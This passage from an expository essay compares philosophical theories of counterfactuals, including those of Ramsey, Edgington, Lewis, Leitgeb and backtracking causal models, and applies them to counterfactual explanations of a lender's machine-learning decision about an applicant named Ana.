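Ramsey knew that the choice of which facts to keep could reverse a verdict. In a 1928 note that Sisti discusses, Ramsey considers what he would have done if a certain meeting had not taken place. He is healthy and likes exercise. If he also keeps the fact that the secretary is careful, he concludes that he would have gone for a walk, since a careful secretary sends no notice of a meeting that isn't happening. If he instead keeps the fact that he received a notice, he concludes that he wouldn't have gone. Ramsey required the facts he kept to be compatible with the antecedent under the laws one believes, and Sisti doubts that the notice meets this requirement. The requirement doesn't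 help in Ana's case, because low savings are compatible with a high income.

Using the earlier chances, as Skyrms does, gives 0.8. Before the coin $C$ lands, the conditional chance of high savings given high income is the same in both structures that fit the lender's files, so the clerk doesn't need to know which structure is right. By contrast, an intervention on Ana's income gave about 0.78 in structure A and 0 in structure B.

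Under Edgington's condition about later facts, the answer again depends on the causal structure. In structure A, Ana's savings depend on her income, so the clerk cannot keep them fixed, and the answer remains 0.8. If her background value $U$ also counts as an independent fact, her low savings imply that $U$ is at least 0.1, and the answer becomes 0.78, the same as Pearl's. In structure B, income has no effect on savings, so Edgington's condition, taken literally, requires the clerk to keep her low savings fixed, and the answer is 0.

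That last result is open to dispute. In structure B, Ana could still have had a high income only before the coin settled her occupation, and a different occupation could have changed her savings too. If "causally independent" means independent of whatever would have made the antecedent true, we can't hold her low savings fixed. Edgington does not claim to have removed this kind of difficulty. She thinks every theory of counterfactuals has to specify what we hold constant when we suppose something false, and that hers has to do this by choosing the right probability distribution.

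### Conditional probabilities without a ratio

A mathematical repair lets the clerk remain certain that Ana's income is low. Ordinary probability theory starts with unconditional probabilities and defines conditional ones as ratios. The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi did the reverse in the 1950s. They took conditional probability as basic and required it to obey a product rule:

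$$P(A\wedge B\mid D)=P(A\mid D)\;P(B\mid A\wedge D)$$

The unconditional probability of $A$ is then its probability given something trivially true. A conditional probability can have a value even when its condition has probability zero.

For Ana, let $A$ be high income and $B$ be approval, with $D$ trivially true. The clerk assigns probability 0 to her having a high income, so the product rule requires only that $0 = 0\times P(B\mid A)$. Any value of $P(B\mid A)$ satisfies this, so the clerk may assign 0, 0.8, or anything in between without breaking a rule. The repair makes the question meaningful but doesn't help answer it, so the clerk still needs a reason to keep or drop the assumption that Ana's savings are low.

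Keeping the ratio and stipulating a value where it is undefined works much worse. Günther and Sisti note that Adams at one point set a conditional probability to 1 whenever its condition has probability 0. The clerk would then have to accept both "had Ana's income been high, the model would have approved her" and "had Ana's income been high, the model would have refused her".

### From "if" to "because"

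Gärdenfors's *Knowledge in Flux* (1988) uses belief revision to define explanation. To explain a fact, one first withdraws the belief in it. A proposed explanation must then make the fact more probable than it was after the withdrawal. To withdraw the belief that the model refused Ana, the clerk must also drop the beliefs about her low income and low savings, since each of them, with the model's rule, implies a refusal. The probability of refusal is then the rate among all applicants, which is 60%. Adding back either her low income or her low savings raises it to 100%. Each feature therefore explains the refusal, even though the model would still have refused her if only one of them had been changed on the form.

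The withdrawal matters because Gärdenfors's Ramsey test makes it too easy to accept conditionals whose two parts one already believes. If a person believes that Munich is in Germany and that Lund is in Sweden, supposing the first doesn't change her beliefs, so she still believes the second and must accept "if Munich is in Germany, then Lund is in Sweden". Ramsey thought that "because" was just "if" with an antecedent known to be true, so on his view she would also have to accept "Lund is in Sweden because Munich is in Germany".

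Hans Rott's remedy, as Günther describes it, adds a second condition that one must no longer believe the consequent after supposing that the antecedent is false. This blocks the case of Munich and Lund. But whether a clerk can accept that the model refused Ana *because* her income was low then depends on what else the clerk would believe on supposing that it was high. A clerk who still believes that her savings are low still expects a refusal and must reject the "because" sentence, while one who gives up that belief can accept it.

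Günther and Holger Andreas strengthened the test differently. One suspends judgement about both the antecedent and the consequent, adds the antecedent, and checks whether the consequent follows from one's explicit beliefs. In Ana's case, suspending judgement about the refusal already removes the belief that her savings were low, because that belief and the model's rule together imply the refusal. The rule stays because general laws have priority. Adding the belief that her income was low then yields the refusal, so "because her income was low" passes, and "because her savings were low" passes in the same way.

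This version determines which of Ana's facts to drop, but it covers what is enough for a refusal, not what the model would have done if her income had been higher. Under it, a tower explains its shadow but the shadow does not explain the tower, a case where Rott's analysis fails. Günther reports that explanations in some other cases are still symmetrical, and he and Andreas propose a stricter version for them.

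Gärdenfors, Rott, Andreas and Günther all start from Ramsey and write about explanation in general. Eric Wang, Pasha Khosravi and Guy Van den Broeck developed a related idea for machine learning in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021), using conditional probabilities instead of the Ramsey test. They look for a small set of a person's features such that, given only those features, the model would very probably reach the same decision. The probability is taken over the kinds of people in the data.

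Ana's lender approved an applicant with high income and high savings. The probability of approval is 0.8 given only her high income, and 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89, given only her high savings, so savings alone would be enough for anyone content with 85%. These figures depend only on the table, so they are the same in structures A and B. Some scores that divide a prediction among its features use conditional probabilities in a similar way. The "probabilistic contrastive counterfactuals" of Galhotra and colleagues are different, despite the name, because they are probabilities of Pearl's interventional counterfactuals.

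### Should a lender use this reading?

Edgington's work suggests the following argument for applying the probabilistic reading to counterfactual explanations:

1. Before an event, one's confidence in "if $A$ happens, $C$ will" should equal the probability of $C$ on the supposition of $A$.
2. If $A$ then fails to happen, and nothing else relevant comes to light, one should be equally confident that if $A$ had happened, $C$ would have.
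3. So the probability of $C$ given $A$, from a standpoint where $A$ was still open, measures the acceptability of the counterfactual.
4. A counterfactual explanation is a counterfactual, and whoever gives one should be as confident in it as this measure allows.

Edgington supports the second step with the case of a patient, Fred, whose doctor is 90% sure that an operation will cure him. Fred declines it. The doctor has learned nothing new about the operation and says that it would very likely have cured him. A theory might count this counterfactual as true only if Fred recovers in *every* relevant possibility where the operation goes ahead. The doctor would then have to call it certainly false, because she knows that he wouldn't recover in some of them. It would be odd if Fred's refusal alone reduced her confidence from 90% to zero.

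A defender of truth could relax the standard by requiring the consequent to hold in only almost all of the relevant possibilities. Edgington replies with a lottery argument, which applies to Ben's raffle of a thousand tickets. Under the relaxed standard, "Had Ben bought a ticket, it would not have been number 1" would be true, and so would the corresponding sentence for every other number. Together, these sentences imply that he would have bought a ticket with no number.

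The argument applies less well to Ana than to Fred, because the lender *has* learned something relevant about her, namely that her savings are low. The second step doesn't cover her case, so we still have to choose between 0.8 and 0. Edgington's condition about independent facts may settle the choice, but only for somebody who knows whether income affects savings.

Without such causal knowledge, the reading can yield advice based on a mere sign of the outcome. In Beckers's safety deposit box example, the probability of a loan given a box is 1, so a lender could tell a poor applicant that with a box she would have got the loan. Edgington can reject this, since renting a box would not have changed the applicant's savings. But Edgington also insists that a conditional need not report a cause. In a case she adapts from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a leaflet that may be a hoax forecasts rain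 and announces that the council will oil the roads. Rain would be evidence that the leaflet is genuine, and so that the roads will be oiled. This makes "if it rains, the roads will be slippery" acceptable, even though rain itself never makes these roads slippery. An applicant given such a conditional as advice would naturally read it as causal.

Acceptability can also vary with what a speaker knows. Suppose that one of three people, X, Y or Z, committed a crime. An investigator who has ruled out Y accepts "if X didn't do it, Z did", while another who has ruled out Z accepts "if X didn't do it, Y did", and neither has made a mistake. Using earlier chances to assess counterfactuals reduces this problem because it gives both investigators something objective to estimate. A lender that uses its present beliefs instead could give two applicants with identical files different explanations because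 the clerks handling them had read different pages.

Complete antecedents raise a separate difficulty. The law-school row with a grade-point average of −1.6 had no earlier chance of describing a real student, so going back in time gives no conditional chance for it, although anyone can run the network on that row and get a prediction. The neglected end of Ramsey's footnote suits this case better than degrees of belief do. Ramsey says there that when the antecedent is certainly false, the question is what follows from a law, and in this case the law is the network's formula.

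## Truth, closest worlds and the probability of a conditional

Suppose the lender tells Ana, "Had your income been high, you would have been approved", and she complains to a regulator that this is false. The regulator can find the statement false only if it has a truth condition. If conditionals have only degrees of acceptability, as Adams held, the regulator can find at most that the lender was overconfident.

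The best-known truth condition comes from two philosophers, Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973. A possible world, in their sense, is a complete way that things could be, and some worlds resemble the actual one more than others do. To evaluate "had $A$ been so, $C$ would have been so", take the worlds where $A$ holds, keep those most similar to the actual world, and check $C$ there. If $f_A(w)$ is the set of $A$-worlds closest to world $w$, then

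$$A\,\square\!\!\rightarrow C \text{ is true at } w \quad\text{exactly when}\quad C \text{ holds at every world in } f_A(w)$$

The boxed arrow is Lewis's symbol for the counterfactual "if". Similarity between worlds supplies the conditions that speakers leave out. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a glass that would have broken if someone had dropped it. This depends on two unstated conditions, a hard floor and something like the Earth's gravity, and the closest worlds where someone drops the glass have both.

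### Inputs as worlds

Similarity between whole worlds is notoriously vague, but Asher and colleagues make it measurable for a classifier by treating each possible input as a world and using the distance between inputs. The person's real input is the actual world. In the simplest version, every feature is yes-or-no and the distance is the number of features on which two inputs differ. A counterfactual that lists some feature values is then true exactly when making those changes, and no others, produces the stated output.

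Ana's input is (0, 0), where the first value is income and the second is savings. Two inputs have high income: (1, 0), which differs from hers in one feature, and (1, 1), which differs in two. The model refuses the closer one, so the lender's sentence is false. An intervention on the income field gave the same verdict, but that computation kept savings fixed directly, whereas here savings stay fixed because changing them would move the input further from Ana's.

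The theory completes a partial antecedent by selecting the closest input that satisfies it. In the three-feature model of Ignatiev and colleagues, an explanation of the output for (1, 0, 0) that named only the second feature was incomplete. On the closest-world condition, "had the second feature been 1, the output would have been 1" is true, because the closest such input is (1, 1, 0) and the model outputs 1 there.

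If the antecedent is complete, distance has no effect on truth. Only one input satisfies the antecedent, so it is the closest on any measure, and the counterfactual's truth depends only on the model's output there. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed uses distance to choose which of many true counterfactuals to offer. Two lenders with the same model but different distance measures may therefore give an applicant different explanations that are both true. With partial antecedents, the lenders may also disagree about which counterfactuals are true.

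### A different distance, a different verdict

Any distance that adds up a separate penalty for each changed feature makes Ana's sentence false, since changing income alone always costs less than changing income and savings together. But statisticians often use a distance, named after P. C. Mahalanobis, that takes account of how features vary together. For a change of $a$ in income and $b$ in savings, its square is

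$$d^2=\frac{a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S)+b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(I)-2ab\,\mathrm{Cov}(I,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(I)\,\mathrm{Var}(S)-\mathrm{Cov}(I,S)^2}$$

Among the lender's applicants, the variance of income is 0.25, the variance of savings is 0.2475 and their covariance is 0.175. Changing Ana's income alone gives a squared distance of 7.92. Changing both features gives 4.72, because high income and high savings usually go together. Now (1, 1) is the closest high-income input, and the model approves it, so the lender's sentence is true.

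The second distance contains no more causal information than the first, though it may look more realistic. It depends only on the loan files, which are the same in structures A and B, so it makes the sentence true even in structure B, where a raise would not have affected Ana's savings. Asher and colleagues say that the simple distance treats the features as independent and as covering everything causally relevant, and that both assumptions are false for typical learning algorithms.

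### When several worlds are equally close

Suppose that exactly one feature of the input (1, 0, 0) had been different. Three inputs are tied at distance 1, and the model outputs 0 on (0, 0, 0) and 1 on the other two. Lewis requires the consequent to hold in all the closest worlds, so "the output would have been 1" and "the output would have been 0" are both false. Stalnaker's theory always selects a single closest world, but when several candidates are equally good and give different results, he treats the conditional as indeterminate.

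Ben could have bought any of a thousand raffle tickets, one of which wins, and the worlds in which he buys each ticket are equally close to the actual one. "Had Ben bought a ticket, he would have lost" is therefore false for Lewis and indeterminate for Stalnaker, although almost anyone would say it.

Ignatiev and colleagues include the ties in the explanation. Building on a 2023 logic by Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini, they collect all the nearest inputs that change the output and join them with "or". For (1, 0, 0) this gives "had the second or the third feature been 1, the output would have been 1". Unlike a search that stops at one answer, this includes all the nearest alternatives. But the list can grow exponentially with the number of features, and it may be infinite if a feature can take infinitely many values. That is partly why Ignatiev and colleagues prefer explanations that join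 feature values only with "and".

### Lewis's triviality proof

If a conditional has a truth condition, it also has a probability, which is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. If this always equalled the conditional probability $P(C\mid A)$, Adams's thesis would need no special notion of acceptability, because the acceptability of a conditional would simply be its probability of being true.

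Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, showed that this cannot work except in trivial cases. His target was the "if" of the clerk who hasn't opened the file and thinks, "If this applicant's income is high, the model will approve her." Write $A\to C$ for whatever proposition that sentence expresses. The assumption is that

$$P(A\to C)=P(C\mid A)$$

holds for the clerk's present beliefs, and still holds after the clerk learns something. To learn $B$ is to replace every $P(X)$ with $P(X\mid B)$. Suppose also that $A$ has some chance of being true with $C$ and some chance of being true without it. The proof takes five lines.

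1. Any proposition's probability is a weighted average over the cases where $C$ is true and where it is false:
$$P(A\to C)=P(A\to C\mid C)\,P(C)+P(A\to C\mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)$$
2. If the clerk learns $C$, the assumption holds for the new beliefs, so
$$P(A\to C\mid C)=P(C\mid A\wedge C)=1$$
3. If the clerk learns $\neg C$ instead, the same reasoning gives
$$P(A\to C\mid \neg C)=P(C\mid A\wedge\neg C)=0$$
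4. Putting these values into line 1 gives
$$P(A\to C)=1\cdot P(C)+0\cdot P(\neg C)=P(C)$$
5. But the assumption holds for the original beliefs as well, so
$$P(C\mid A)=P(C)$$

Let $A$ be high income and $C$ be approval. The model approves 80% of high-income applicants and 40% of all applicants. Line 5 would make these two rates equal, so income would have to be irrelevant to approval.

The assumption is too strong at line 3. Take structure A, and let $A\to C$ be the proposition that the model would approve the applicant if someone set her income to high. This is true of 80% of all applicants, which matches the conditional probability. Now the clerk learns that the model has refused the applicant, as it does 60% of the time. The proposition is false of the 10% of applicants who have high income and low savings. It is true of the 5% who have only high savings. Another 45% have neither, like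 Ana, and it is true of 35 of those 45 percentage points. Its probability given a refusal is therefore 40/60, or two-thirds. But the conditional probability of approval given high income *and a refusal* is 0, so the equation no longer holds once the clerk learns of the refusal.

*Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (Lewis, 1986) answers two objections. The first is that nobody's total evidence is as unspecific as "not $C$". Lewis showed that a contradiction still follows if people learn only which of a finite set of mutually exclusive evidence reports is correct. The second is that sensible people never become completely certain of their evidence. Lewis derived a contradiction again by letting the evidence become more probable without its probability reaching 1.

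### Ways round the proof

Adams and Edgington deny that there is any such proposition, so line 1 has nothing to divide into cases. However, this means giving up Ana's complaint. Adams's theory also does not cover conditionals that contain other conditionals, such as "if Ana would have been approved had her income been high, the lender should tell her so".

One can also hold that conditionals are true or false but restrict the equation. Lewis assumed that "if" expresses the same proposition whatever the speaker believes, and Bacon (2014) drops this assumption in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*. On his version, what the sentence expresses depends on which evidence is salient, and the equation applies to a person with that evidence in that context. He constructs models to show that this is consistent. But then a clerk with a closed file and a clerk with an open one can express different propositions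 with the same words, which is awkward for a regulator who wants to know whether the lender's statement was true.

A related approach gives a conditional no truth value when its antecedent is false. Among the remaining cases, the share in which the conditional is true is the conditional probability. This doesn't help with counterfactual explanations, because their antecedents are always false. The approach has trouble even with ordinary conditionals, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out. In "the model will approve her if her income is high and refuse her if it is low", one half always has a false antecedent, so on the simplest version of the approach the whole sentence could never be true.

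The remaining option is to replace conditioning with another way of supposing.

### Imaging

Conditioning on high income throws out the low-income applicants and scales up the rest until their shares add to 1. Imaging, which Lewis introduced in the 1976 paper, throws nobody out. It takes each world where the antecedent is false and moves that world's probability to the closest world where the antecedent is true. Worlds where it is already true keep what they have. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, give a formula that amounts to

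$$P_A(w)=\sum_{v\,:\,f_A(v)=w}P(v)$$

for the case where each world $v$ has a single closest $A$-world. With similarity measured by counting changed features, the lender's population moves like this:

| Income | Savings | Share now | After conditioning on high income | After imaging on high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
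| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The model approves only the top row, so the probability of approval is 0.45 by imaging and 0.8 by conditioning. The gap comes mostly from the 45% of applicants who have neither high income nor high savings. Conditioning excludes them because it counts only applicants who already have a high income, while imaging gives them a high income and leaves their savings low. For Ana alone, imaging moves all the probability from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where the model refuses her.

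When there is always a single closest world, imaging on $A$ gives the probability that the counterfactual is true, because the counterfactual is true at a world exactly when imaging moves that world's probability to a world where $C$ holds. Imaging also passes the test that conditional probability failed. The imaged probability of approval is 1 among approved applicants and 0.05/0.60, or one-twelfth, among refused applicants. The weighted average is $0.40\times 1+0.60\times\tfrac{1}{12}=0.45$, which equals the imaged probability for the whole population.

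When several $A$-worlds tie for closest, the imaged probability of $C$ can differ from the probability that the counterfactual is true. In Ben's raffle, it is natural to spread the actual world's probability evenly over the thousand ticket-buying worlds, which makes the imaged probability that he loses 0.999. But "he would have lost" is certainly false by Lewis's truth condition. Schwarz notes that Lewis intended imaging to give the probability of $C$ on the counterfactual supposition of $A$, which Lewis distinguished from the probability that the counterfactual is true.

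### Putting causes into the similarity

Imaging gave 0.45 for the population and 0 for Ana. Intervening on income in structure B gives the same results, because imaging with a distance that counts changed features leaves savings unchanged. To get the results for structure A, imaging needs a different measure of distance.

Rosella and Sprenger describe Pearl's result that imaging agrees with intervention under two conditions. Worlds must count as equally close if they agree on everything the intervention cannot affect, and the moved probability must be divided among them in proportion to the probability they already have. Suppose the description of structure A starts with income and leaves out its cause, the coin. Savings are downstream of income, so (1, 1) and (1, 0) are equally close to Ana's row. Her probability splits between them in the ratio 0.40 to 0.10, which gives a 0.8 chance of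 approval. If the worlds also record her background value $U$, which income cannot affect, the answer is 0.78, as in Pearl's three steps. The closest-world theory can therefore give the answer for either structure, but only if we already know which structure is right and define similarity to fit it.

Rosella and Sprenger's own example is a firing squad. A captain gives a signal half the time. Each of two soldiers fires with probability 0.9 after a signal and 0.1 without one. The prisoner dies with probability 0.9 if both fire, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Learning that he died raises the probability of a signal to 0.82. The probability that he would have lived if the first soldier hadn't fired is then 0.598 if we intervene on that soldier and 0.752 if we condition on his not firing. Conditioning gives the higher figure because it treats his not firing as evidence that there was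 no signal and that the second soldier didn't fire either.

Their procedure updates only the variable at the top of the model, here the captain's signal, and treats everything below it as random again. For structure A without $U$, it gives Ana 0.8. Her low savings then have no bearing on how she would save with a high income.

The main aim of their paper is to handle antecedents that contain "or", such as the ones that ties produce. An intervention sets variables to definite values, and "the first or the second soldier didn't fire" does not specify any. Rosella and Sprenger average over three interventions: on the first soldier, on the second, and on both. Each gets a weight inversely proportional to the number of causal dependencies it breaks, which is one for either soldier and three for both. The weights are therefore 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and

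$$\tfrac37(0.598)+\tfrac37(0.598)+\tfrac17(0.9)\approx 0.64$$

Imaging on the same "or" gives about 0.56 or 0.57, depending on which worlds count as closest. Both values are lower than the result of any of the three interventions. Rosella and Sprenger reasonably regard this as a defect, because it is hard to see how the prisoner's chances could be worse when at least one soldier holds fire than when a particular soldier does.

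But their average has an odd consequence for a deterministic model. Take "had Ana's income or her savings been high on the form, she would have been approved". Suppose the model refuses her if only one is high and approves her if both are. Any positive weights then give the sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, even though the lender knows her whole form and can run the model on all three alternatives. The probability reflects how much weight each way of making the "or" true is given, not any uncertainty about Ana. Rosella and Sprenger leave open whether their figure is the probability of the counterfactual sentence, and say that linguistic experiments would have to settle it.

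### Truth as very high chance

Lewis's requirement that the consequent hold in *every* closest world is hard to meet when chance is involved. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, relaxes it. On his account, "had $A$ been so, $B$ would have been so" is true at a world exactly when the conditional chance of $B$ given $A$ at that world is close to 1. This chance is an objective feature of the world, independent of what anyone believes. "If the match were struck, it would light" can then be true despite a tiny chance that a struck match stays unlit. Ben's sentence can also be true, provided that 0.999 counts as close enough to 1.

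On this account, "Had Ana's income been high, she would have been approved" is false, because the conditional chance of approval given high income was 0.8 before the coin landed, and 0.8 is not close to 1. "Had Ana's income been high, she would have been refused" is also false, since its chance was 0.2. To tell Ana something true, a lender has to include the number and say that she would have had an 80% chance of approval if her income had been high.

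We can now measure a clerk's attitude to the sentence in two ways. The first is its acceptability on the supposition, which is the chance the clerk expects, 0.8. The second is the clerk's confidence that the sentence is true, meaning that the chance is close to 1. This confidence is 0 for a clerk who knows the chance is 0.8. Leitgeb shows that the two measures agree if the world is deterministic. Suppose Ana's $U$ already had its value, and in structure A this settled how she would save on a high income. The chance was then either 1 or 0, and both measures are 0.78. Leitgeb also proves, with a triviality result of his own, that the measures cannot always agree in a chancy world. He argues that the difference normally doesn't matter for a flat assertion, but it matters a good deal for a case like Ana's.

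Edgington's lottery argument still applies to Ben's raffle for any cut-off below 0.999, so anyone who accepts such a cut-off cannot freely combine true counterfactuals.

### Lewis-style conditionals with causal rules

Lewis separated causal from backtracking counterfactuals by allowing a "small miracle". The closest world where Ana's income is high and the coin is unchanged has to break the law that ties her income to the coin. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by treating a small miracle as a minimal change in the causal rules. In its logic, a state consists of a list of facts and a list of causal rules. One state is at least as similar to the actual state as another if it keeps every actual rule and every actual fact that the other keeps.

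They use this to define the cause of a particular event, which researchers usually define by intervention. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, though Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In one of the closest states without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock still doesn't hit the bottle, contrary to the rule that it would have, and the bottle survives. So the bottle *might* have survived without Suzy's throw but would still have shattered without Billy's, which makes only Suzy's throw a cause. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues prove that conditionals of this kind match the standard interventional definition whenever the causal graph contains no loops.

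The proof removes intervention from the definition of a cause but keeps the causal rules, which contain the same information as Pearl's equations. A lender still has to choose between structures A and B.

Because this logic counts facts and rules separately, few "would" conditionals are true in it. In one of the paper's examples, pressing a key makes a video-game character jump. "If the player pressed the key, the character would jump" is not true, because the closest states include one where the character jumps, which changes an extra fact, and one where the key has lost its function, which gives up a rule. Only "might jump" holds, unless the antecedent adds that the rule stays in place. Similarly, "Had Ana's income and savings both been high, she would have been approved" fails because in one closest state the lender's model has a different rule and refuses her. Asher and colleagues avoid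 this problem by using the same classifier in every world, and we can do the same here by admitting only states that keep the model's rule. Anyone who explains a model's decision presumably assumes that the rule stays fixed.

### What counts as a false explanation

A regulator who took up Ana's complaint would reach different findings depending on which of these accounts they used. The table compares the lender's sentence with a complete version, in which her income and savings are both high.

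| Account | An explanation is false when | Income high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest input, counting changed features | the model gives another output on some closest input | false | true |
| Closest input, Mahalanobis distance | the same | true | true |
| Closest world in structure A, keeping Ana's $U$ | the model refuses her in that world | true if $U$ is below 0.8, otherwise false | true |
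| Adams and Edgington | never; it can only be unacceptable | acceptable to degree 0.8, or 0 if her low savings stay | acceptable to degree 1 |
| Leitgeb | the conditional chance is not close to 1 | false, at a chance of 0.8 | true |
| Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues | the consequent fails in some closest state | false | false, unless the model's rule stays in place |

The regulator can check the complete version just by running the model. Checking the lender's actual sentence requires the regulator to first choose a distance, a causal structure or a threshold, because the lender supplied none of these.

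A true explanation can leave out an important cause. In an example from Asher and colleagues, a bank tells a woman who earns €50,000 a year that she would have got the loan if she had earned €100,000. This is true, but she would also have got the loan on €50,000 if she had been a man.

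## The backtracking reading: keep the causal laws and change the earlier conditions

In structure B, Ana's income depends only on her occupation. Under the interventional reading, she has a high income but keeps an occupation that never pays one. Lewis's closest world requires a small miracle to produce the same result. An ordinary speaker might say that if Ana's income had been high, she would have had a different job. That speaker is backtracking, which means reasoning from the antecedent back to the earlier conditions that would have produced it, and then forward to the consequent.

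In a deterministic model, the equations and the background variables together settle everything, so for something to have gone differently, either an equation must have failed or the background must have been different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, by Julius von Kügelgen, Abdirisak Mohamed and Sander Beckers, gives the example of a deterministic firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, both riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. Without an order, none of this happens. Suppose the first rifleman had not shot. An intervention stops only him, so the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner dies. If all the equations hold instead, the first rifleman didn't shoot because there was no order and so no signal, and the prisoner lives.

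Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers agree with Woodward that interventional and backtracking counterfactuals have different truth conditions and suit different questions, and they don't want backtracking to replace intervention. Backtracking suits diagnosis, where one asks how the past would have had to differ for the present to differ.

### A second copy of the background

Their definition keeps every equation of the structural causal model and adds a second copy of its background variables. The first copy, $u$, describes the actual background, and the second, $u^*$, describes the imagined one. A closeness rule $P_B(u^*\mid u)$ connects them by giving the weight of each imagined background when the actual one is $u$. If $z$ is the evidence about a person, the probability that $Y$ would have been $y^*$, had we observed $X$ to be $x^*$, is

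$$P_B(y^*\mid x^*,z)=\frac{\sum_{u,u^*}P(u)\,P_B(u^*\mid u)\,\mathbf 1[Z(u)=z]\,\mathbf 1[X(u^*)=x^*]\,\mathbf 1[Y(u^*)=y^*]}{\sum_{u,u^*}P(u)\,P_B(u^*\mid u)\,\mathbf 1[Z(u)=z]\,\mathbf 1[X(u^*)=x^*]}$$

One can compute this in three steps:

1. Take every pair of an actual and an imagined background. Keep the pairs in which the actual one fits the evidence and the imagined one makes the antecedent true, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
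2. For each imagined background, add up the probabilities of the pairs that contain it.
3. Run the unchanged equations on the imagined backgrounds, and add up the probabilities of those that make the consequent true.

The rule usually gives more weight to imagined backgrounds $u^*$ that are closer to the actual background $u$, for example by making the weight proportional to $e^{-d(u^*,u)}$ for some distance $d$. It can instead weight each $u^*$ by its ordinary probability $P(u^*)$, regardless of the actual background.

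### Ana's answers

Ana's coin $C$ landed 0, and her $U$ is at least 0.1. In structure B, her income can be high only if the imagined coin lands 1, which gives her the better-paid occupation. The antecedent doesn't determine the imagined value of $U$, so the closeness rule has to.

If only her occupation may vary, $U$ keeps its actual value, and the probability of approval is 0.78, the same as for an intervention on her occupation. If the rule also redraws $U$ independently, the probability is 0.8, which is the plain conditional probability of approval given high income. The two are equal because the evidence about Ana cancels out of the fraction when the rule doesn't depend on the actual background. If only $U$ may vary, the coin stays at 0 and her income cannot be high, so the fraction is zero over zero and the query has no answer.

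An earlier proposal by Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp, which *Backtracking Counterfactuals* treats as a special case, keeps each background variable's actual value with some probability and otherwise redraws it. Keeping $U$ half the time gives Ana 0.79.

| What may differ from Ana's actual background | Probability of approval | Agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation only | 0.78 | intervention on occupation |
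| Occupation, with $U$ redrawn half the time | 0.79 | |
| Occupation, with $U$ always redrawn | 0.80 | conditioning on high income |
| $U$ only | undefined | |

The backtracking reading therefore lies between intervention and conditioning, and its position depends on how much of Ana's actual background the imagined case keeps. But the intervention at one end of this range is on her occupation. No closeness rule gives the answer 0 that we got by intervening on her income, because that answer requires a high income in a low-paid occupation, which the equation $I=O$ rules out.

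Structure A gives the same answers, because $C$ and $U$ determine income and savings in the same way in both structures. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers prove that two models give identical backtracking answers, under any closeness rule, if their equations turn each background setting into the same values of the variables. A lender therefore doesn't need to know which of the two structures is correct to get the backtracking answers.

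For this reason, they expect backtracking answers to be easier to get from data, but Ana's case only partly supports this. The loan files also don't show how $U$ works, and that alone means the answer for a changed occupation could be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.89, just as for an intervention in structure A.

### From the decision back to the input

The bank's sentence goes from a higher income to an approval, but the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed goes the other way. It starts from a different decision and looks for what the input would have been. Backtracking fits this search because it keeps the model's formula in place, so a different output requires a different input. Intervening on the output would only overwrite the refusal and leave the form unchanged.

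Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers make this the basis of a definition. Suppose the model returned $y$ on the input $x$. The input explains why the output was $y$ and not $y^*$, in contrast to an alternative input $x^*$, if the change would most probably have come about through $x^*$:

$$x^*\in\arg\max_{x'}P_B(x'\mid y^*,x,y)$$

In their view, the original search neither backtracks nor intervenes, because it holds the unmentioned features fixed whatever the causal laws are. (It does intervene on the model's input fields, but not on the applicant's circumstances.) They show that one can recover a variant of the search by adding a condition to the formula that those features keep their actual values.

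The link is easiest to see if each feature has its own background variable and no feature affects another. We can then treat the features as the background. With weights proportional to $e^{-d}$, the most probable input that changes the output is the nearest one, which the search returns. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) derives a more general version in which the search minimises a distance between background values.

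Ana's lender approves only applicants with both a high income and high savings, so if it had approved her, both would have been high. For the lender that approves anyone with either a high income *or* high savings, a search that changes as few features as possible changes only one of the two. But if only Ana's occupation may vary, then had this lender approved her, her income would certainly have been high, and her savings would also have been high with probability 0.78. The most probable explanation therefore changes both features.

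This describes well how somebody like Ana would have come to be approved, but not the lender's rule, because under that rule either feature is enough. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* recommends backtracking for contesting, understanding or diagnosing a decision, and intervention for advice. But in this case, someone who wants to understand the model's rule would learn more from changing one field at a time.

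### Learning the equations from images

Nobody can write down by hand the equation that turns a few background numbers into a photograph. Kladny and colleagues train a separate neural network for each equation, choosing networks that can also run backwards, at least approximately, to recover the background values from an observation. Their method, DeepBC, then solves

$$\arg\min_{u'}\sum_i w_i\,\|u'_i-u_i\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad F_S(u')=x^*_S$$

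Here $F_S$ computes the antecedent variables from the background variables, $x^*_S$ contains their imagined values, and a larger weight $w_i$ penalizes changes to background variable $i$ more heavily. This gives the single most probable counterfactual, while a second version draws random samples.

They tested DeepBC on Morpho-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that vary in stroke thickness and brightness. In their causal model, thicker strokes tend to make a digit brighter. They asked what each digit would have looked like if it had been brighter, and compared the results with those of an interventional method. DeepBC made the digits both brighter and thicker, as bright digits in the collection tend to be. The interventional method left the thickness unchanged and produced bright digits with unusually thin strokes. When they asked about a different thickness instead, the two methods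 agreed, because thickness has no causes in the model apart from its own background variable.

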